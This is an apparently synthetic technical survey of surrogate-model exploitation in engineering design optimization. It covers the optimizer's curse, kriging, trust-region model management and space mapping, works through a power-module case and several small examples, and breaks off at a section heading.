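# Surrogate model exploitation in design optimization: how optimizers find a cheap model's errors, and how engineers have responded

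## What surrogate exploitation is and why optimizers find a model's errors

Surrogate exploitation occurs when an optimization algorithm chooses a design because an approximate model, called a surrogate, overestimates its performance. One accurate simulation of a wing, an engine part or a circuit can take hours, so engineers simulate a few dozen or a few hundred designs, fit a fast surrogate to the results, and let the algorithm search the surrogate. The surrogate overestimates some designs and underestimates others. Because the algorithm looks for the best predicted value, it tends to choose a design that the surrogate overestimates, and that design then does worse in the accurate simulation than predicted. Engineers have optimized on fitted approximations since the 1950s, and much of the methodology they have developed for doing so is a response to this problem.

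### A power module in 2026

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, October 2026) describes one such search from beginning to end. The part being designed was the substrate of a power module, the component that switches current in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters. The substrate is a ceramic plate with a copper layer on each face. A designer chooses the three thicknesses and one of four ceramics, and wants little warpage after moulding, low tensile stress in the brittle ceramic and low plastic strain in the solder. A finite-element simulation, which divides the module into small elements and computes how they deform through the manufacturing steps, took 2.9 hours per design.

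Yeh ran the simulation for 60 designs, kept 12 for testing, and used the other 48 to train a support vector regression (a method that fits a smooth function to scattered data) for each of the three outputs. Optimizers then searched the fitted functions, using 20,000 evaluations per run, each taking milliseconds. From their results, Yeh selected the best compromises and the best designs for each goal. This gave 13 distinct designs, and Yeh ran the finite-element simulation on them.

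Warpage predictions had a mean error of 0.5%, but ceramic stress was underestimated. The predicted stress was 13% and 17% too low for the compromise designs of the two better optimizers, and 26% too low for the designs chosen for lowest stress. The fitted function put the stress in those lowest-stress designs at about 9.6 megapascals (MPa), below the 10.55 MPa of the best of the 60 original designs, but the simulation gave 12.9 and 13.0 MPa. The two optimizers had gone to the edges of the permitted range. On their final trade-off fronts, 82% and 69% of the designs had some thickness within 1% of a limit, where, according to Yeh, the database is sparsest.

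Yeh then added the 13 simulated designs to the training data, refitted the model and searched again. The stress error fell to between 1% and 3% at the compromise designs and to about 10% at the lowest-stress designs. After a further round, with eight more designs in the training data, the error at the lowest-stress designs was just under 10%. In all, Yeh ran 23 extra simulations and found a design with 5% less warpage than any in the database. But the lowest stress among the simulated candidates was 12.86 MPa, worse than the 10.55 MPa Yeh had before the search began.

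Overestimates of stress did harm too, and re-simulating the chosen designs could not have exposed them. One of the 12 test designs, a thin ceramic between thick copper layers, has a simulated stress of 10.8 MPa, close to the best in the database. The fitted function overestimated its stress by 11.8 MPa, so a search for low stress on that function would tend to avoid it.

When Yeh repeated four designs on a finer mesh, the stress measure changed by between −16% and +15%, because the averaging rule selects different points in the ceramic when the mesh changes. Yeh therefore calls all the stress results "indicative". Yeh trained and checked the function on the same mesh, so a difference in mesh can't explain the gap between prediction and simulation. It is unclear how much of the last 10% a better fit could remove, or what stress a physical module would show.

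### Terms

A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation, usually fitted to data, that stands in for a slow simulation or physical test. Yeh's three regressions are surrogates. The simulation or test is called the *high-fidelity evaluation*. Engineers treat its result as the truth within a study, although it can also be wrong. Yeh's finite-element model, for example, misses the measured warpage of real modules by 15% to 34%. A *low-fidelity model* is a faster, less accurate physics-based model of the same system, such as one with a coarser mesh or simplified equations. Engineers can use it as a surrogate or combine it with a fitted surrogate.

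*Verification* means running the high-fidelity evaluation on a design chosen using the surrogate. The *prediction gap* is the difference between predicted and verified performance, and is positive when the surrogate overestimated performance. For Yeh's lowest-stress designs it was about 3.4 MPa. Those designs were *false optima*, which are optima of the surrogate but not of the high-fidelity evaluation. *Surrogate exploitation* happens when an optimizer converges on designs whose predicted quality comes from surrogate error. An *infill point* is a new design that engineers evaluate at high fidelity during the search and add to the surrogate's data, as Yeh did twice. The *training distribution* is the range and density of the designs used to fit the surrogate.

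### The optimizer's curse

A surrogate can be right on average and still mislead a search. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is that value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 standard deviations below its estimate.

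Ben-Haim also gives a proof that needs no normal distribution. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its unbiased estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_j\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $j$, and the right one because no estimate exceeds $V_{i^*}$. The last term averages zero because $j$ does not depend on the estimates, so the first term, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

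Its size depends on how many designs are compared. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws by $(0.2069\,\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$. The second column below applies this formula to designs that are all equally good. The other two columns are for designs whose true quality also varies normally, with the same standard deviation as the error. All values are in standard deviations of the error.

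| Designs compared | Winner's expected error, all equally good | Winner's lead over the average design, quality varying as much as error | Part of that lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In every row of the last two columns, half of the winner's apparent lead is error and half is real, so searching the surrogate is still worthwhile. With 100 designs, the search finds one that is 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect model.

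The error grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 20,000 candidates, the number in one of Yeh's runs, the formula gives 4.0, which is too high because surrogates are smooth and neighbouring designs share most of their error. Smith and Winkler showed why shared error reduces the problem, using an example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The analyst picks the option with the higher estimate. That estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case the expected disappointment is zero.

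Real differences between designs also reduce the disappointment, though less than the 2006 paper reported. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler withdrew one set of simulated figures. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21. Small separations matter most for an optimizer because its last steps compare designs close to an optimum, where true quality hardly changes from one design to the next and small errors decide the ranking.

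### What a correct model of the error would do

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the analyst states how true values are likely to be distributed, and then ranks the options by their posterior means, that is, by the average true value given the scores. If true values are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean for a score $s$ is

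$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

With $\tau=\sigma$ the factor is one half, which gives the halves in the table. Choosing the design with the highest posterior mean leads to no expected disappointment, however many designs are compared. This is because the posterior mean is the average true value over all cases with the same data, and the choice depends only on those data.

Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the probabilities from somewhere. His alternative rule needs no probabilities. The analyst sets an acceptable value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. His objection is a strong one in design work, where an engineer with 48 simulations has little evidence about how wrong the surrogate is at designs nobody has simulated. A posterior's formal guarantee holds only if the world matches the prior, so having the guarantee is not evidence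 that the prior is good.

The prediction gap can therefore help show whether a search allowed correctly for model error. One design that performs worse than predicted is weak evidence of a problem, because even under a correct posterior some designs do worse than predicted and others do better, and the differences cancel on average. If the gap stays positive over many searches, either the assumed error is wrong or nobody allowed for error. Yeh's lowest-stress designs did worse than predicted in all three rounds, and Yeh had ranked them by the regression's prediction alone, with no allowance for error.

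The same selection can affect verified results if the high-fidelity evaluation is noisy, as a physical test or a random simulation is. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), which tunes clinical trial designs by simulation, selects the configuration with the best surrogate posterior mean among those already evaluated. It then runs a new, independent evaluation of that configuration, because the outcome seen during the search is probably too good.

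### Kriging

The surrogate that comes closest to supplying such a posterior is kriging, or Gaussian-process interpolation, which geologists developed in the early 1960s to estimate ore underground from scattered core samples. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, set out the version that engineers use for computer simulations. It treats the unknown function as a constant $\mu$ plus a deviation with variance $\sigma^2$, and assumes that deviations at nearby designs resemble each other. For designs $x$ and $x'$ with $k$ variables, the correlation between the deviations is

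$$\exp\Big[-\sum_{h=1}^{k}\theta_h\,|x_h-x'_h|^{p_h}\Big].$$

The correlation is one when the designs coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. When $\theta_h$ is large, even a small change in variable $h$ lowers the correlation noticeably. The exponent $p_h$, between 1 and 2, sets how smooth the function is in that direction. The engineer estimates all these parameters from the simulated designs by maximum likelihood.

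Let $y$ be the vector of simulated results, $R$ the matrix of correlations among the simulated designs, $r$ the vector of correlations between a new design $x$ and each of them, and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. The prediction is

$$\hat y(x)=\hat\mu+r'R^{-1}(y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu).$$

The prediction starts from the estimated mean and moves up or down according to how far neighbouring results lie above or below it. The correlations in $r$ give closer neighbours more weight, and the matrix $R^{-1}$ reduces the weight of designs that carry the same information. For example, suppose two simulated designs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the new one. Each gets a weight of 0.5 if they are unrelated to each other, but only about 0.25 if they nearly coincide.

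The squared standard error is

$$s^2(x)=\sigma^2\left[1-r'R^{-1}r+\frac{(1-\mathbf 1'R^{-1}r)^2}{\mathbf 1'R^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right].$$

The term $r'R^{-1}r$ is the uncertainty the neighbouring data points remove, and the fraction adds a little back because $\mu$ is an estimate. At a design the engineer has already simulated, $r'R^{-1}r$ equals one and the fraction vanishes. The standard error is then zero, which is right because a deterministic simulation would return the same answer again. Far from all data, $r$ is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the mean and the standard error rises to about $\sigma$. With a single data point and a known mean, the formula reduces to $s=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is $0.44\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $0.87\sigma$ at 0.5. For noisy tests, current notation includes a noise variance on the diagonal of the matrix, as in *Maximally Robust Satisficing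 Bayesian Optimization* (2026), so some uncertainty remains at the data as well.

If the true function behaved like a draw from this model with known parameters, the kriging prediction would be a correct posterior mean, and the true value at the optimizer's chosen design would match the prediction on average. In practice, engineers estimate the parameters from a few dozen points and use one set for the whole design space. Jones and colleagues insisted on cross-validating the model before using it. Their method then chooses each infill point by expected improvement, which combines the prediction with its standard error, but the standard error can also be badly wrong.

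### Why the search ends where data are thin

An optimizer would select designs with favorable random errors even if the surrogate were equally reliable everywhere. The second cause of exploitation is that the surrogate is less reliable for some designs, and the search moves towards them. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents use a surrogate to look for better aircraft wings, describes both causes: the surrogate's error has mean zero for a randomly chosen design, but its variance is largest away from the training data, where optimization leads the search.

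Suppose a surrogate scores 100 designs close to its data with an error of 0.5 and 100 designs far from it with an error of 2, and true quality varies by 1 in both groups (all standard deviations). The best score among the near designs averages 2.8, and by the formula for the posterior mean, that design's true quality averages about 2.2. The best score among the far designs averages 5.6, but that design's true quality averages only 1.1. A search on raw scores will nearly always return the far design, although it is on average about half as good. The choice is worse because the spread of the errors differs between designs. Gelman (2026), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, points out that the curse itself is an inflated estimate and need not involve a bad decision. That is true when all errors have the same spread, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

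The effect is stronger when a design has many variables, because most of the space open to the optimizer is then far from any data. *WingBench* describes a wing by 38 standardized variables, each of which can range from −3.5 to 3.5. Data with unit variance in 38 directions lie about 6 units from their centre, while a corner of that box is more than 21 units away. Even in a space with only four variables, such as Yeh's, searching for an exceptional design leads the optimizer away from ordinary ones, because an exceptional design is by definition unusual.

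Running the same search with and without a surrogate can show whether a bad result comes from the surrogate or the optimizer. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) did this for designs that block a band of frequencies (band-stop) or pass one (band-pass), using either a surrogate alone or a high-fidelity solver to evaluate every candidate. The search reached the target most often with the solver in both tasks, so the optimizer could find good designs. The surrogate alone gave significantly worse results for the band-stop target, but the search could still find good band-pass designs. The paper suggests this may be because band-pass behaviour is more common in the design space and the search could stay within the training data.

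### Why good test accuracy does not rule it out

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its $R^2$ on held-out designs, which they simulate but leave out of the fit. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the simulation results that the surrogate explains, with 1 for a perfect fit. The held-out designs normally come from the training distribution, so the score measures average error over designs like those in the data. An optimizer, however, returns a handful of designs that it selected for their predicted values.

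Suppose a surrogate is perfect except that it rates one design in 1,000 too high by five standard deviations of true quality. These errors lower its $R^2$ from 1 to about 0.975. A test set of 12 designs has roughly a 1% chance of including one of the overrated designs. A random sample of 20,000 candidates would include about 20, and an optimizer searches for high scores like theirs.

*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing on-chip inductors for millimetre-wave circuits, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that the surrogate predicts will match the target almost perfectly but that shows a large mismatch in electromagnetic simulation, even though the surrogate did well on held-out data. The predicted and simulated curves can look alike, with the peak shifted just far enough to miss the specification. According to *HFORD*, this happens when a global search leaves the region covered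 by the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance.

Yeh's three outputs show that test accuracy can be a poor guide to the prediction gap. Warpage had a test $R^2$ of 0.99, and its predictions stayed accurate even for a design better than any in the database. Ceramic stress had a test $R^2$ of 0.31, a clear warning of error, although cross-validation on the training designs had given 0.81. Solder strain had a much higher median test $R^2$ than stress, at 0.83. But its best predicted designs fell below the lowest strain in the database, and their predictions were off by up to 33%, a larger error than for stress.

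## Response surfaces and trust regions, 1951 to 2001

The oldest protection against a surrogate's errors is to use it only near designs that the engineer has already tested. In 1951, the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson built a method on this idea for chemical processes, where each high-fidelity evaluation was a run of the process. The experimenter makes a few runs around the current operating conditions, fits a first-degree polynomial to the yields, and makes further runs in the direction where the polynomial rises fastest. When the yield stops improving, the experimenter starts again from the best conditions so far. Close to an optimum, the slope is too small to guide the search, so the experimenter fits a second-degree polynomial, which can have a peak. Engineers call such a polynomial a response surface, and many now use the term for any fitted surrogate.

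### Move limits

Structural engineers took a similar precaution in the 1970s, when a finite-element analysis was too slow to repeat at every step of an optimization. They replaced the analysis with a linear approximation based on the structure's response and derivatives at the current design, and they set move limits, which cap how far each variable may change before the engineer repeats the full analysis. The stress in a bar under a fixed load, for example, is inversely proportional to the bar's cross-sectional area. If an optimizer halves the area, the linear approximation predicts 50% more stress, but the stress doubles. An optimizer that minimizes weight under a stress limit could therefore make the bar too thin. If a move limit restricts the cut to 10%, the approximation predicts a 10% rise in stress, and the true rise is 11%.

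Engineers also improved the approximation. The bar's stress, for example, is exactly linear in the reciprocal of its area, although reciprocal approximations grow without bound as a variable approaches zero. Engineers still set the move limits by judgement. In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues wrote that they knew of no convergence proof for an optimizer with move limits. They added that most of the theory in structural optimization concerned whether the search would reach the optimum of the approximation, which may not be an optimum of the real problem.

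### Why refitting the surrogate is not enough

Instead of limiting the step, engineers can verify each recommended design, add the result to the data and refit the model. In *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, Jones (2001) used functions of one variable to show how this can fail.

In the simplest version, Jones's Method 1, the surrogate is a quadratic. Jones sampled a function with two valleys at eight points, fitted a quadratic by least squares, evaluated the function at the quadratic's minimum, and refitted. The quadratic's minimum was not near either valley. Adding the ninth point hardly changed the curve, so the next minimum was in almost the same place, and further rounds brought no improvement. A quadratic in one variable has only three coefficients, and no choice of them gives a curve with two valleys, however much data the engineer collects.

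Method 2 replaces the quadratic with a surface that passes through every data point, such as a spline or a kriging model. A new data point therefore always changes the surrogate if the surrogate was wrong there. On the same function, Method 2 found the bottom of the right-hand valley accurately by the third round, but it missed the deeper valley on the left. On another function, it stopped at a point that was not even a local optimum, because the spline's minimum coincided with a point already in the data.

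A small calculation shows how that happens. Suppose the true function is $x^3-2x^2+1$ between 0 and 2, and the engineer has evaluated it at $x=0$, 1 and 2, getting 1, 0 and 1. The parabola through these points is $(x-1)^2$, which has its minimum at $x=1$. Evaluating the true function there gives the predicted value, so the prediction gap is zero and the surrogate doesn't change. But the true function has a slope of −1 at $x=1$ and falls to −0.19 at $x=4/3$. A zero prediction gap at the chosen design therefore doesn't show that the design is optimal.

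Jones concedes that the surrogate's minimum is unlikely in practice to coincide exactly with an existing data point. But a practical search needs a stopping rule, and one that stops when the two are close enough could cause the same failure. His remedy is to sample a little to either side before stopping, so that the surrogate's slope matches the true slope. In the calculation above, one extra evaluation at $x=1.1$ gives −0.09, and the cubic through the four points is the true function. Even with matching slopes, the next step can overshoot the valley and land on a design no better than the current one, as it did on Jones's third function, so the search also needs a limit on step length.

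### The trust-region method

A trust region is a move limit that the algorithm resizes based on how accurate the surrogate's last prediction was. Mathematicians had developed the method for quadratic approximations, and Alexandrov and colleagues extended it to the kinds of surrogate that engineers use. Let $f$ be the high-fidelity function, which the engineer wants to minimize, and $x_k$ the current design. Each round has five steps.

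1. Correct the cheap model so that the result, $a_k$, has the same value and the same slope as $f$ at $x_k$.
2. Minimize $a_k$ over steps $s$ no longer than the radius $\Delta_k$.
3. Verify the proposed design $x_k+s$ with the high-fidelity evaluation.
4. Compute the gain ratio, which is the actual improvement divided by the predicted improvement:
$$r=\frac{f(x_k)-f(x_k+s)}{f(x_k)-a_k(x_k+s)}.$$
5. Move to the new design if it lowers $f$, and otherwise stay. Reduce the radius if $r$ is small (typically below 0.10), enlarge it if $r$ is large (typically above 0.75), and otherwise leave it alone.

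The gain ratio equals one minus the prediction gap divided by the predicted gain. A gap equal to the predicted gain makes the ratio zero, and a larger gap makes it negative. The rule doesn't reduce the radius when the design turns out better than predicted, because that error has not misled the search.

Suppose the truth is $2(x-1)^2$, the cheap model is $(x-3)^2$ and the search starts at $x=0$. On its own the cheap model recommends $x=3$, where the truth is 8, against 2 at the start. To correct it, note that the truth at the start has value 2 and slope −4, while the cheap model has value 9 and slope −6. Subtracting 7 and adding $2x$ removes both differences:

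$$(x-3)^2-7+2x \;=\; x^2-4x+2.$$

With a radius of 2, the corrected model is lowest at $x=2$, where it predicts a value of −2, a gain of 4. Verification gives a true value of 2, the same as at the start, so the actual gain is zero. The algorithm rejects the step and halves the radius. With a radius of 1, the model is lowest at $x=1$. The predicted gain is 3 and the actual gain is 2, a ratio of 0.67, so the algorithm accepts the step and keeps the radius. This point is the true optimum, and when the algorithm corrects the model again there, the slope is zero and it proposes no further move.

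The correction can also be multiplicative. The engineer computes the ratio of the true value to the surrogate's value, approximates that ratio by a straight line around the current design, and multiplies the surrogate by the line. (Space mapping, which dates from 1993, adjusts the surrogate's inputs instead of its output.) In the example, the product is $(\tfrac{2}{9}-\tfrac{8}{27}x)(x-3)^2$. Within a radius of 2, its minimum is at $x=1.5$, where the true value is 0.5, so the algorithm accepts the first step. Beyond $x=3$, the product falls without limit, and at $x=10$ it predicts −134 when the true value is 162. Matching the value and slope at the current design does not limit the error far away, so the method needs a radius as well as a correction.

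### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The proof uses the fact that the corrected model has the right value and slope at the current design, so its relative error in predicting a gain shrinks as the radius shrinks. If the slope of $f$ is not zero, a small enough radius therefore produces a step that lowers $f$, and the search can't get stuck at that design as Method 2 did.

Alexandrov and colleagues adapt a theorem that M. J. D. Powell published in 1975. The theorem assumes that $f$ is bounded below and has a uniformly continuous gradient, that the curvature of the corrected models stays within a fixed bound, and that every step achieves at least a fixed fraction of the decrease available along the steepest slope within the radius. The basic version, for unconstrained problems, then guarantees that the slope of $f$ comes arbitrarily close to zero at some of the designs the search visits.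 If the algorithm accepts a step only when the gain ratio exceeds a fixed positive threshold, the slope tends to zero along the whole sequence of designs.

A design with zero slope is a stationary point. It is usually a local optimum, but it can also be a flat spot with better designs beside it, as in Jones's fourth function. Researchers call this result "global convergence" because it holds from any starting design, but the search may not find the global optimum. The theorem also doesn't establish how many high-fidelity evaluations the search needs, which depends on how well the surrogate predicts beyond the first small step.

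### An airfoil test with a misleading cheap model

Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, measured the saving in what they expected to be close to the worst case. They minimized the drag of a two-element airfoil at 0.75 times the speed of sound by changing its angle to the flow and the vertical position of its flap. The high-fidelity model included the viscosity of the air, and the low-fidelity model ignored it. Viscosity matters so much at these conditions that changes that lowered the drag in one model raised it in the other.

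| | High-fidelity analyses | High-fidelity gradient computations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer, accurate model only | 14 | 13 | about 12 hours |
| Trust-region method with both models | 3 | 3 | about 2.4 hours |

The trust-region search also ran the fast model 19 times and computed its gradient 9 times, but each fast analysis took 23 seconds, compared with 21 minutes for an accurate one. The drag coefficient fell from 0.0171 to 0.0148. Alexandrov and colleagues plotted the corrected model and found that the multiplicative correction at the starting design had reversed the fast model's trend, and the search reached the solution in the next round. In their earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, where the fast and accurate models solved the same equations on coarser and finer meshes, the saving was about threefold.

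A fivefold saving with a poor low-fidelity model is impressive, but the problem had only two variables, and the team wanted larger tests before drawing conclusions. In the worst case, the corrected model predicts well only at the current design, so the engineer has to recalibrate it at every step, and the method becomes an ordinary optimizer with some extra low-fidelity computation. The method also requires the gradient of the high-fidelity model, which in this test took between one and two times as long to compute as the analysis itself.

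### Searching without derivatives

Many simulation programs provide no gradient, and small numerical errors can make an estimated gradient useless. Pattern search uses no gradients. It lays a grid over the design space and compares the current design with its neighbours on the grid, at most two per variable. If a neighbour is better, the search moves there, and if none is, it halves the grid spacing. The search has its own convergence theory but needs many evaluations.

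In *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates* (1998), Booker, Dennis and colleagues used a surrogate to reduce the number of high-fidelity evaluations. As Jones describes the method, a kriging model predicts the value at each grid point, and the search evaluates the most promising points first. It refines the grid only after high-fidelity evaluations have ruled out all the neighbours of the current best point. A poor surrogate therefore wastes evaluations but can't make the search stop at a false optimum.

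In *Model-Assisted Pattern Search Methods for Optimizing Expensive Computer Simulations*, Siefert, Torczon and Trosset compared this approach with fitting one surrogate and trusting its optimum. Each strategy had 50 evaluations per run. The one-shot strategy used 49 of them on designs spread across the space, fitted a kriging model, and used the last to evaluate the model's minimum. A run succeeded if its best value was closer to the global minimum than to the next-best local minimum. The table gives the number of successes in 1,000 runs on five standard test functions.

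| Strategy | Three Shekel functions, 4 variables | Hartman function, 3 variables | Hartman function, 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot surrogate | 0, 0, 0 | 629 | 0 |
| Pattern search alone | 28, 25, 19 | 525 | 0 |
| Pattern search with surrogate | 261, 213, 181 | 897 | 566 |
| The same, favouring uncertain designs | 260, 293, 280 | 954 | 664 |

In auxiliary experiments, minimizing the one-shot surrogate rarely gave a better design than the best of the 49 already in the data. This worked mainly when one of those 49 happened to fall near the global minimum, which is much more likely in a small space. On random functions of two variables, it found the global minimum more often than surrogate-assisted pattern search in nine cases out of ten, but with four or five variables it almost never did. Also favoring designs where the kriging error is large usually helped, which suggests that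 some designs should be chosen to improve the surrogate as well as to minimize it.

Trust-region methods can also work without exact gradients. Instead of exact matching, they require the surrogate to be "fully linear", meaning that throughout a region of radius $\Delta$ its error in value is at most a constant times $\Delta^2$ and its error in slope is at most a constant times $\Delta$. Andrew March and Karen Willcox, aerospace engineers, met this condition by evaluating both models at suitably spread points near the current design, interpolating the difference between them, and adding the result to the faster model. In *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps*, Gratton and Vicente (2012) showed that a derivative-free trust-region search can also try designs from any other surrogate or rule of thumb and still converge to a stationary point.

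### Neural networks as local models

A neural network is not necessarily fully linear, which limits how a trust-region search can use it. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, trained small networks on the points that an optimizer had already evaluated. They tested the networks on 117 problems, made by combining 13 mathematical functions with three sizes (4, 8 and 16 variables) and three starting points. A solver counted as successful on a problem if it achieved at least 99.999% of the best solver's improvement.

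| Method | Problems solved, of 117 |
|---|---|
| Gradient search with finite differences | 67 |
| The same, with a network proposing extra designs | 84 |
| The same, with the network's gradient replacing the estimated one | 65 |
| Trust-region search with quadratic models | 88 |
| The same, with a network proposing extra designs | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, a published trust-region program | 103 |

The gradient search benefited from the network when the network only proposed designs. The search accepted a proposed design if it decreased the true function enough. When the network supplied the gradient, the search still checked each step against the true function, but no step based on the network's gradient passed, and the search fell back on finite differences 678 times. Bian and Xie caution that the two arrangements also differ in computation per round and in the data the network receives, so the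 comparison doesn't completely isolate the network's role.

They also measured how the network's error depends on the size of the region. In a region of radius 3.2, the largest gradient error was 1.57 times the typical gradient, so the network's gradient could send the search uphill. At a radius of 0.01 the error was 5.5%, and it had barely fallen over the last sevenfold reduction in radius. Trust-region methods reduce the radius after a bad prediction, which works only if the model becomes accurate as the region shrinks. The first-order correction would remove the error at the centre, but it requires the true gradient, which isn't available in these problems.

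Adding the network to the trust-region search brought no gain. Bian and Xie attribute this to the limited "room" for improvement in the original method, which already fits a good quadratic to the same evaluations. Their 64-variable results also show how easily a weak baseline can mislead. Py-BOBYQA solved 12 of the 13 problems, the network-assisted search solved 7, and their own trust-region code solved 5. When the comparison was only with their own code, networks seemed to have an advantage in large problems.

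Noise weakens the safeguard because the acceptance test then compares two uncertain results. When Bian and Xie raised the noise from zero to 1% of the function's value, the number of designs the network proposed fell from 18,682 to 152, mostly because the underlying search stopped earlier. In a simulated inventory problem with starting costs between 222 and 239, adapting the acceptance test to noisy results saved 10.4 cost units, while adding the network saved nothing.

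### When the better design is far away

The radius keeps the search where the surrogate is reliable, but this can also keep it away from the best design. Suppose the true function in the worked example had a second valley at $x=10$ with a value of −5. Starting from $x=0$, the algorithm would take the same steps as before and stop at $x=1$, with a value of 0. Even a surrogate that modeled the second valley correctly would not help, because the valley lies outside the radius. The gain ratio would not reveal the missed valley either, since it measures the surrogate's accuracy only at designs the search has proposed.

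A search that stays local cannot guarantee finding the global optimum of a general continuous function. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas (1987) that this guarantee requires evaluations that eventually come arbitrarily close to every design. The survey *Surrogate-based methods for black-box optimization* (Vu, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2016) therefore distinguishes trust-region methods, which reach stationary points, from methods that search a surrogate of the whole space. Developers of language models accept a similar restriction when they penalize a model for moving far from its starting point during training.

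The usual remedy is to run the search from several starting designs. If one random start in ten leads to the best design, an engineer needs 22 starts for a 90% chance of finding it. At 2.4 hours per search, as in the airfoil test, the 22 searches would take 53 hours, more than four times as long as the single conventional search that the method was meant to shorten.

TuRBO, which David Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds restarts into the algorithm. It is a kriging-based search designed for problems with dozens of variables or more, where a surrogate of the whole space is uncertain almost everywhere. TuRBO fits a separate kriging model inside each of several boxes, each centred on the best design found in that box. A box doubles in size after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures in a row. When a box becomes very small, TuRBO discards it and starts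 a new one elsewhere. Most evaluations go to the boxes whose models predict the best designs. TuRBO therefore uses fewer evaluations in poor valleys than 22 complete searches would, but it can still miss a narrow valley if no box starts near it.

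## Space mapping between coarse and fine models, from 1993

Space mapping, which the electrical engineer John Bandler devised in 1993 for microwave circuits, adjusts a fast model's input, whereas a trust-region correction adjusts its output until it agrees with the accurate model near the current design. Microwave engineers had fast circuit formulas based on years of experience, and slow electromagnetic simulations that solved the field equations for the exact shape of the metal. They call the fast model the coarse model and the accurate one the fine model. A formula can describe a part's behaviour well but link it to the wrong dimensions, so Bandler kept the formula and looked for the inputs with which it reproduced the simulation.

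### A resonator in two simulations

A half-wave resonator is a conducting strip that resonates when half a wavelength fits along it. For a strip in air, the ideal formula gives the resonant frequency in gigahertz (GHz) as 150 divided by the length in millimetres, so a target of 5 GHz requires a length of 30 mm.

Suppose the fine model behaves as if the strip were 2 mm longer than it is. A simulation of the 30 mm strip then returns 4.69 GHz. The engineer solves the formula for the length that gives 4.69 GHz and gets 32 mm. Since the strip acts 2 mm too long, the engineer shortens it to 28 mm. The second simulation returns 5.00 GHz, and the design is finished.

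Correcting the output would have been slower. At 30 mm, the formula overestimates the frequency by 0.31 GHz. Subtracting that error and solving again gives 28.24 mm, where the true frequency is 4.96 GHz. The input correction works in one step because the error in this example is a constant shift in length.

In general, let $f(x)$ be the fine model's response to a design $x$, usually a curve over many frequencies, and let $c(z)$ be the coarse model's response to an input $z$. The mapping $p$ assigns to each fine design the coarse input that fits it best:

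$$p(x)=\arg\min_z \lVert c(z)-f(x)\rVert .$$

Engineers call this fitting step parameter extraction. It takes one fine simulation and a search of the coarse model, which takes little compute. In the example, $p(x)=x+2$. The engineer first optimizes the coarse model to get its best input $z^*$, then looks for a fine-model design $x$ with $p(x)=z^*$.

In the original method, the engineer simulates several designs around the coarse optimum, extracts a coarse input for each, and fits a linear function to the pairs by least squares. With six variables, a linear function needs at least seven pairs. *Aggressive space mapping*, which followed in 1994, needs no such preparation. It starts by assuming that coarse and fine dimensions change together one for one, and it uses every simulation to test the current best guess. Each step $h_k$ solves

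$$B_k h_k=-(p(x_k)-z^*),\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+h_k ,$$

where the matrix $B_k$ estimates how the extracted input changes when the fine design changes. $B_0$ is the identity matrix. After each simulation, a formula that Charles Broyden published in 1965 updates the estimate:

$$B_{k+1}=B_k+\frac{(p(x_{k+1})-z^*)\,h_k^{T}}{h_k^{T}h_k}.$$

If the strip instead behaves as if it were 10% longer plus 1 mm, the 30 mm strip has an extracted length of 34 mm. That is 4 mm over the 30 mm target, so the first step shortens the strip by 4 mm. At 26 mm, the extracted length is 29.6 mm, which is 0.4 mm too short. Broyden's formula changes $B$ from 1 to $1+(-0.4)/(-4)=1.1$, the true rate at which extracted length changes with actual length. The next step lengthens the strip by $0.4/1.1=0.36$ mm, and the 26.36 mm strip resonates at 5.00 GHz on the third simulation.

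### Two microwave filters

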